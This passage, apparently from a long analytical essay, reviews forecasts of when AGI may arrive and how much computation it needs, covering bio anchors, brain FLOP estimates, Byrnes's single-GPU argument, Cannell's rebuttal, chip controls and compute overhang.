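Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Computers have drawn more power than the brain's 20 W since the 1940s, but passing that figure was no reason to expect thinking machines. Yudkowsky thought that FLOP were no better a guide without knowledge of the algorithm that would use them.

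He also expected researchers to find new methods long before the 2050s. If current methods would take thirty years to succeed, people would spend those years looking for better ones, and some would find them. Forecasters could not use the anchors to predict when this would happen, because a new method might not fit on a scale of steady algorithmic progress.

One reply is that Cotra estimated when a single expensive route would become affordable, without assuming that developers would take it, and that a cheaper route would only bring the date forward. This defends the calculation but makes it much less useful as a forecast. If most of the uncertainty lies on the early side, 2052 is closer to a latest plausible date than to a median, and Yudkowsky's complaint was partly that people would read it as a median.

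Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Cotra on the report, defended such anchors by arguing that they had predicted the course of AI better than most people would have expected. The older forecasts partly support his view. In the early 1970s, Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. According to Moravec, many long-time AI researchers in 1998 found a wait of a few centuries more believable than one of a few decades. The computers of the early 1970s, which had less than a hundred-millionth of the speed of one RTX 4090, did not become intelligent, and capable AI has not taken centuries. Moravec's chart suggested the 2020s, which was a better guess than either view.

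*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly credits Cotra, because AI has improved mostly through companies building huge data centres, and effective compute has remained a workable measure of progress. The retrospective finds no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected. It treats the reasoning models that arrived around 2024 as too small a change to upset a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

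That judgement is disputable, because reasoning models improved on long tasks much faster than the growth in training computation would suggest, and they moved part of the cost from training to use. A forecast that tracks only training costs can't account for that shift. Yudkowsky has done better than Cotra on the date so far. He expected AI well before 2050, either because current methods would pay off quickly or because new ones would appear, and current methods did improve quickly. But this doesn't confirm his claim that the anchors carry no information, since correcting one growth rate alone brought their date close to the forecasts he preferred.

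### How far the brain estimate moves the date

Because computing power grows exponentially, these forecasts are not very sensitive to the brain estimate. In the debate over Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg suggested counting the signals between cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons. This gave 10^16 operations per second, 100 times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, a brain estimate 100 times higher delays the forecast date by only seven to ten years. Between his two books, Moravec raised his brain figure tenfold and lowered his target price tenfold, but his forecast date hardly changed.

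Cotra's method is more sensitive to the brain estimate, because a larger estimate implies both more computation per second and more parameters to train. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the parameters, a tenfold larger brain estimate requires 100 times as much training computation. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, training computation would then vary by a factor of 10^8. Effective compute would grow by that factor in about fourteen years at 3.6-fold a year, or in about eight years at 10.7-fold a year.

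A date that comes out roughly right is therefore weak evidence for the brain estimate behind it. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030, as the corrected model forecasts. A brain estimate ten times higher or lower would have moved that forecast by about two years, and a slightly different horizon or rate of algorithmic progress could have offset the change. The retrospective also notes that the forecast barely changes if one discards every anchor except the brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the extreme anchors cancel out. It leaves open whether this happened because averaging worked as intended or by luck.

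The amount of computation that transformative AI needs is also still unknown, because AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Developments since 2020 have tested Cotra's growth rates but not her estimate of this amount. Existing models provide some indirect evidence. On software tasks, GPT-5 works at roughly human speed with at most a fiftieth of the 10^16 FLOP/s in Cotra's formula, so that figure was too high for this kind of work. It could be too high or too low for work that models can't yet do, such as running a laboratory for years.

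The horizon anchors have not been cleanly tested either. Cotra's horizon is how long it takes to get feedback on a training sample. The retrospective confuses this with the length of task a finished model can complete when it rules out the shortest horizon because models can already do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the economy. Models trained largely by predicting the next token can now complete tasks thousands of times longer than a token takes to read. If anything, this supports Cotra's view in 2022 that short-horizon training might achieve a lot. The shortest anchor also requires 10^31 FLOP by 2020 standards, so systems trained with less could not have refuted it.

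### A brain anchor in an economic model

Some models that look beyond today's AI still use brain estimates. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation could affect the economy, links three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute for training and running AI. The second uses that compute to determine what fraction of the economy's tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. This part draws on Moravec's work from 1976 and on Cotra's report. The third calculates the effect on economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

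The GATE model depends on how much computation is needed for the last and hardest tasks to automate, which can't be measured because AI can't do them yet. GATE uses a figure close to the brain's, about 10^24 FLOP a year for each worker, or 3×10^16 FLOP/s. The yearly total happens to equal the lifetime anchor's, which is spread over 32 years of learning. The rate is 32 times the middle brain estimate and about three times Cotra's estimate for running a transformative model.

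With that requirement, the AI chips running at the end of 2026 could support about 2.5 million such workers at peak speed. This is far below the hundreds of millions implied by GPT-5's token use, but the two numbers are compatible because the lower one is for the hardest work in the economy and the higher one is for work that models already do. GATE lets users change the requirement, which is sensible because there is little evidence for any value. *GATE* acknowledges that the model leaves out the supply and quality of data and treats algorithmic progress, the input that caused most of the error in Cotra's forecast, as a single number.

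### What current forecasts use instead

Most forecasters no longer need a brain estimate to forecast the next few years, because they can measure what models do. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that a model can complete about half the time. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, used it in the original version of its forecasting model to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

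That model kept the outline of Cotra's, estimating how much effective compute the Automated Coder would require and when a company would have that much. But it estimated the requirement by extrapolating the time horizon to longer tasks, so it used data on existing models in place of the brain comparison, the parameter count and the feedback horizon. The extrapolation has its own weak point, which is deciding how long a task an AI must complete before it can take over a job. According to the retrospective, the group guessed that a horizon of a few weeks to a few months would be enough for AI to start seriously improving itself.

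In November 2026 the group moved further from Cotra's approach. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

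A measured speed-up in research is closer to what the group wants to predict than any count of synapses. If AI makes research faster, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research again, and this can happen whether a brain performs 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s. But the evidence comes from a single company, and faster coding may not speed up discovery by the same amount, since experiments still need chips and time. The speed-up is also harder to check than the older forecasts, because it is measured from staff reports and internal records that few outsiders can see, whereas anyone could compare Moravec's chart with the price of a computer.

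## The argument that one consumer GPU is enough

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) gave a 75 percent chance that a single RTX 4090, the home graphics card in the chip tables above, could run AGI (artificial general intelligence) at human speed. By AGI he means a system that can do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also gave an 85 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run such a system at a fifth of human speed or better.

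Both forecasts are for running a trained system, three years after it becomes widely known how to build one. Nobody knows how yet. Byrnes has in mind a program that learns more like the brain does, and he doesn't expect it to be a language model.

### Lowering the brain estimate to 10^14

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate and lowers three of its inputs. He uses 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15. He traces the higher figure partly to an unexplained number in a talk and partly to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1, since the fastest-firing neurons are small and matter less in an average over synapses. He allows one FLOP per spike through a synapse, while Carlsmith allowed up to 100. He cites a model in which the branches of a cortical neuron do little more than logical ANDs and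 ORs, which would take less than one FLOP.

Multiplying his preferred values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, but he uses 10^14 as a cautious upper limit. That limit is close to the 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s he quotes for the RTX 4090, which is about half the card's rating for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The researcher known as davidad disagreed with the lower inputs and argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would bring the total back up to 10^17.

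Byrnes believes the true requirement is well below 10^14. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them, but this would take orders of magnitude more work to get the same answer. Byrnes thinks that imitating neurons is similarly wasteful, and that programmers who understood the brain's learning method could implement it directly with about a hundredth of the computation, though he admits he has no justification for that figure.

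In December 2025 he added a measurable example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 MHz. One programmer's perfectly accurate emulator, a program that imitates the console, had trouble running at full speed on a 3 GHz PC, whose clock is a thousand times faster. Less accurate emulators had run the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s, so giving up perfect accuracy cut the required clock speed by a factor of about 120.

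The example shows that such savings can be large, but the people who wrote the rough versions knew what the games were supposed to do. Nobody knows the brain's algorithm that well, so the saving for the brain could be much smaller or larger than a factor of 100. The 75 percent forecast doesn't depend on this factor, because the limit of 10^14 doesn't include it.

### Ten gigabytes, then a hundred

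At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10^14 synapses would take up about 4,000 times the card's 24 GB of memory, but Byrnes argues that an adult brain has learned only about 10 GB of information. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 GB and that it holds about 100 times as much vocabulary, celebrity gossip and general knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then fit in 1 GB. That knowledge seems to occupy about a tenth of the cortex, which suggests 10 GB for the whole cortex. A brain that stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 GB, and Byrnes thinks that rate is, if anything, too high.

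This works out to a thousandth of a bit per synapse, while Bartol's team found that the size of a synapse could encode 4.7 bits. Both figures could be right, because Bartol's team measured how much a synapse could hold and Byrnes is estimating how much would remain after compression. The brain has to learn some things many times over. Each small patch of the visual cortex, for instance, must learn to detect edges in its own part of the view, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

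The card can read 1,000 GB per second, so it could go through 10 GB a hundred times a second. Byrnes thinks this is plenty, especially because people often need a hint to recall something they know. That suggests the brain doesn't search its whole memory for every thought.

In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10 GB figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Their text might compress to only about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes was now comfortable claiming only that the total is below about 100 GB. He kept his 75 percent forecast, saying that he had already left plenty of room for error.

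At the new limit of 100 GB, though, the knowledge no longer fits on the card. It would fit in the ordinary memory of a gaming PC, which can hold 128 GB or more, but a typical PC reads that memory at only about 90 GB per second. Reading the 76 GB that don't fit on the card would take most of a second, compared with a hundredth of a second for the original 10 GB. If the true figure is near 100 GB, the forecast depends on most of the knowledge being unused at any moment, a point Byrnes originally offered only as an extra margin.

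The system also needs memory for its current activity. Byrnes expected this to be small because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, and adding even 10 GB of knowledge would exceed the card's memory. A program that didn't represent individual neurons could avoid this problem, so the forecast does rely on the calculator argument here.

### Cannell's thousand GPUs

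The engineer Jacob Cannell argued in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* that early AGI will probably need 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs, mainly for their memory and bandwidth. After reading a draft of Byrnes's post, he objected, as Byrnes understood him, that compressing the brain's memory that much would greatly increase the computation needed.

A commenter on the post illustrated this trade-off with three-dimensional scenes. A neural network can store a scene compactly, but the computer must run the whole network to find the colour of one point. A large table takes much more memory but lets the computer look up each point quickly. On this view the brain is like the table because it has a huge number of synapses but uses only a few at once. The commenter calculated that running 10^14 synapses without compression would take about a hundred RTX 4090s,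 because each card can fetch only 10^12 bytes per second.

Byrnes replied that if the brain used extra memory to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact language model does. He compared GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex that does similar work. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, that tenth would use 3×10^12 FLOP for a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3, including the calculations for learning from that pass, takes 3×10^11 FLOP, which would make GPT-3 ten times more efficient.

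That comparison is too rough to settle the matter. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter, GPT-3 needs about 10^12 FLOP, which reduces its advantage to a factor of three. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the product of Byrnes's own preferred inputs, the brain has the advantage by about the same factor. A lower figure for the brain would strengthen the arithmetic in Byrnes's case, as he points out, but it would also remove his evidence against the trade-off.

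Cannell also doubted that a language model could hold 100 times as much information as a person, since people are more capable. Byrnes answered that people are better mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which depends less on stored knowledge. In 2024 Byrnes accepted the related point that a learner needs more storage than its useful knowledge takes up, because it may have to track enormous numbers of unlikely guesses in case evidence for one builds up. He estimates that these guesses matter for less than 1 percent of spikes through synapses, so a compact store could handle the rest. But he also thinks that real AGI must keep learning while it runs, so the guesses would still have to be stored somewhere.

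Another commenter, who works on chips for running AI models, estimated that 17 H100s could do enough arithmetic to match a brain, but that storing 68 TB of synapse strengths would take 960 GPUs, costing perhaps $50 million. The commenter agreed that better software could greatly reduce the hardware needed, though probably not to one RTX 4090.

Cannell and Byrnes are closer on cost than they appear from these numbers. Cannell thinks a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once if the agents shared most of their memories, which is 1 to 10 GPUs per agent. They mainly disagree about the smallest machine that can run even one agent.

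### Higher forecasts and wasteful early systems

Byrnes cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where 108 people gave a median estimate of 3×10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AI five years after the first one. This is three times the top of Carlsmith's range and 3,000 times Byrnes's limit. Byrnes found only one specific argument for such a high number, from Anthony Aguirre. It starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. Aguirre expected evolution to have brought the brain within a factor of about 100 of this limit, which would mean that it does a vast amount of computation on its 20 W. Byrnes replied that nerve fibres use much of their energy just to carry spikes, which involves no computation.

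He also suspected that the forecasters were instead imagining a giant language model that could pass Metaculus's test but couldn't match von Neumann. Even for such a model, the median now looks high, since GPT-5 needs at most 2×10^14 FLOP/s for software tasks.

Another objection is that the first human-level systems may be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest cluster, and that people will make the important decisions during that period. Byrnes's forecast doesn't cover this period because it allows three years for improvements. He also doubts that the first systems will need such a large cluster, since researchers run far more experiments on small machines than on large ones. A start-up or university group might find a better method first and develop it on whatever hardware it has. If a large company succeeded first, cheap versions would still follow, and people would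 have to prepare for them.

He worries more about lasting inefficiency. If his estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000 or more, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle of the brain, make up for it with more computing power, and still not have found the principle years later.

### Controlling AI by controlling chips

Byrnes cares about the number because it affects whether governments could stop people from running dangerous AI. People had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s when he wrote, apparently mostly for home computers. He argues that if one is enough, only totalitarian surveillance could keep human-level AI under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a home computer from 1995 might eventually be enough, but Byrnes considers that question irrelevant to policy because a gaming PC already leads to the same conclusion. *Thoughts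 on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* looks for a safe limit on hardware but narrows it only to somewhere between a Commodore 64 (a home computer from 1982) and the ten fastest supercomputers.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extends the claim to training. He guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train such a system from scratch, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it. Knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they run would then help governments only slightly. He bases the training guess partly on a comparison with people, who use about 20 times as much computation growing into a 20-year-old engineer as they do in a year of work. He cites an estimate that the same ratio is several hundred million for AI systems, and admits that he can't fully explain the difference.

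Byrnes also expects a full training run to take perhaps two weeks. If one card runs the system at human speed, fitting 20 years of experience into two weeks would take about 500 cards, unless the method needs far less than 10^14 FLOP/s. At the RTX 4090's launch price, 500 cards would cost about $800,000, which many thousands of organisations could still afford.

One AI safety researcher who replied to the post gave about a 3 percent chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. The researcher expects new abilities to work poorly and need a lot of hardware when they first appear, which would give governments some warning.

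Chip controls would be more useful if Cannell is right. A thousand H100s with their servers cost about $40 million and need a data centre, so a government could plausibly keep track of installations that size. Tracking them all would still be a big job, because the chips running at the end of 2026 are equivalent to about 40,000 such clusters. Byrnes also expects the first system's parameters to leak sooner or later, even if only a few companies can train it. After that, control depends on how much hardware is needed to run and adapt the system.

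### Compute overhang

Some people argue that building AGI sooner would be safer because it would leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of chips that could run AGI as soon as someone worked out how. The world adds more and better chips every year. If the method is found late, its users could immediately run huge numbers of copies, or much larger versions, and many more groups would have enough hardware to do so. If it is found early, a shortage of chips would slow its spread, giving people time to study weak systems before they faced strong ones. Supporters add that chips would keep improving during a pause in AI research, so AI could catch up rapidly afterward.

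According to Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued in 2023 that slower progress beyond human-level AI would give people longer to learn from experience how to make it safe. Lovely objected that Altman's plans to expand the supply of chips would work against this strategy. Even if the new chips were busy running existing models, their owners could switch them to a better system as soon as they had one.

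Byrnes thinks the argument is weak because the overhang already exists. If each human-level system needs 10^14 FLOP/s, the AI chips running at the end of 2026 could support about 790 million of them at peak speed, not counting gaming cards. Building AGI a few years earlier would no longer prevent the overhang.

His reply is strongest if his estimate of the requirement is right. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the same chips could run only about 790,000 systems, and each further year of chip production would significantly affect how fast AGI could spread. Even at 10^14 FLOP/s, the overhang could get worse, since a world with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies.

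### What one card can run now

Small language models have improved quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on one RTX 5090, the RTX 4090's successor, performed as well as the best models of any size had 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models of any size were about four months behind the leading closed models in the first part of 2026.

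*The LLM Time Machine*, a personal web page, claims that Qwen 3.6 27B matches or beats Claude Opus 4.5 on several hard benchmarks. These scores call for the same caution as those in Epoch's comparison. The Qwen model's 27 billion parameters take up about 14 GB at four bits each, so it fits on an RTX 4090. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that one 32 GB RTX 5090 will be able to run a model as capable as the much larger GLM 5.2 by late 2027.

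These models run fast enough for one person. In *RTX 4090 한 장에서 오픈 모델 속도, VRAM, 정확도, 라이선스를 재서 공개한* (2026), the developer Jsshin Hamsterlab measured Gemma 4 12B at 97 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, where it used 7.7 GiB of the card's memory. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3.8 27B reached 19.8 tokens per second for a single user in tests on a $4,000 Corsair computer. Both are faster than the 8.3 tokens per second that Epoch uses for human thinking.

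To generate 97 tokens per second in the Gemma result, the card has to read roughly 7 GB of parameters 97 times a second. This uses about two-thirds of its memory bandwidth but little more than 1 percent of its 16-bit arithmetic peak, which supports Cannell's view that a GPU reaches its memory limits long before its arithmetic limits. It also means a gaming card can handle roughly the workload Byrnes imagined, 10 GB read a hundred times a second.

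Larger models can run on one card if most of their parameters stay in the computer's ordinary memory. *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next in Strata on an RTX 4090* (Ganglani, 2026) describes running a model with 125 billion parameters this way at about 100 tokens per second. *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (Axel Labs, 2026) reports 79 tokens per second for a model that takes up 510 GB. But that machine had a server processor and used 468 GiB of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC has. Both models are mixtures of experts. They show that a system can store much more knowledge than fits on the card and still respond quickly, which Byrnes's revised figure of up to 100 GB would require.

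None of these small models comes close to doing science like von Neumann, and even the largest models failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee in November 2026. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because he expects the breakthrough to come from a different kind of program. The small models make his memory estimate more believable, since 7 to 14 GB can hold fluent language, programming skills and a good deal of general knowledge. They are weaker evidence for his claim about training, because developers use large clusters to train even small models, often partly on text written by bigger ones.
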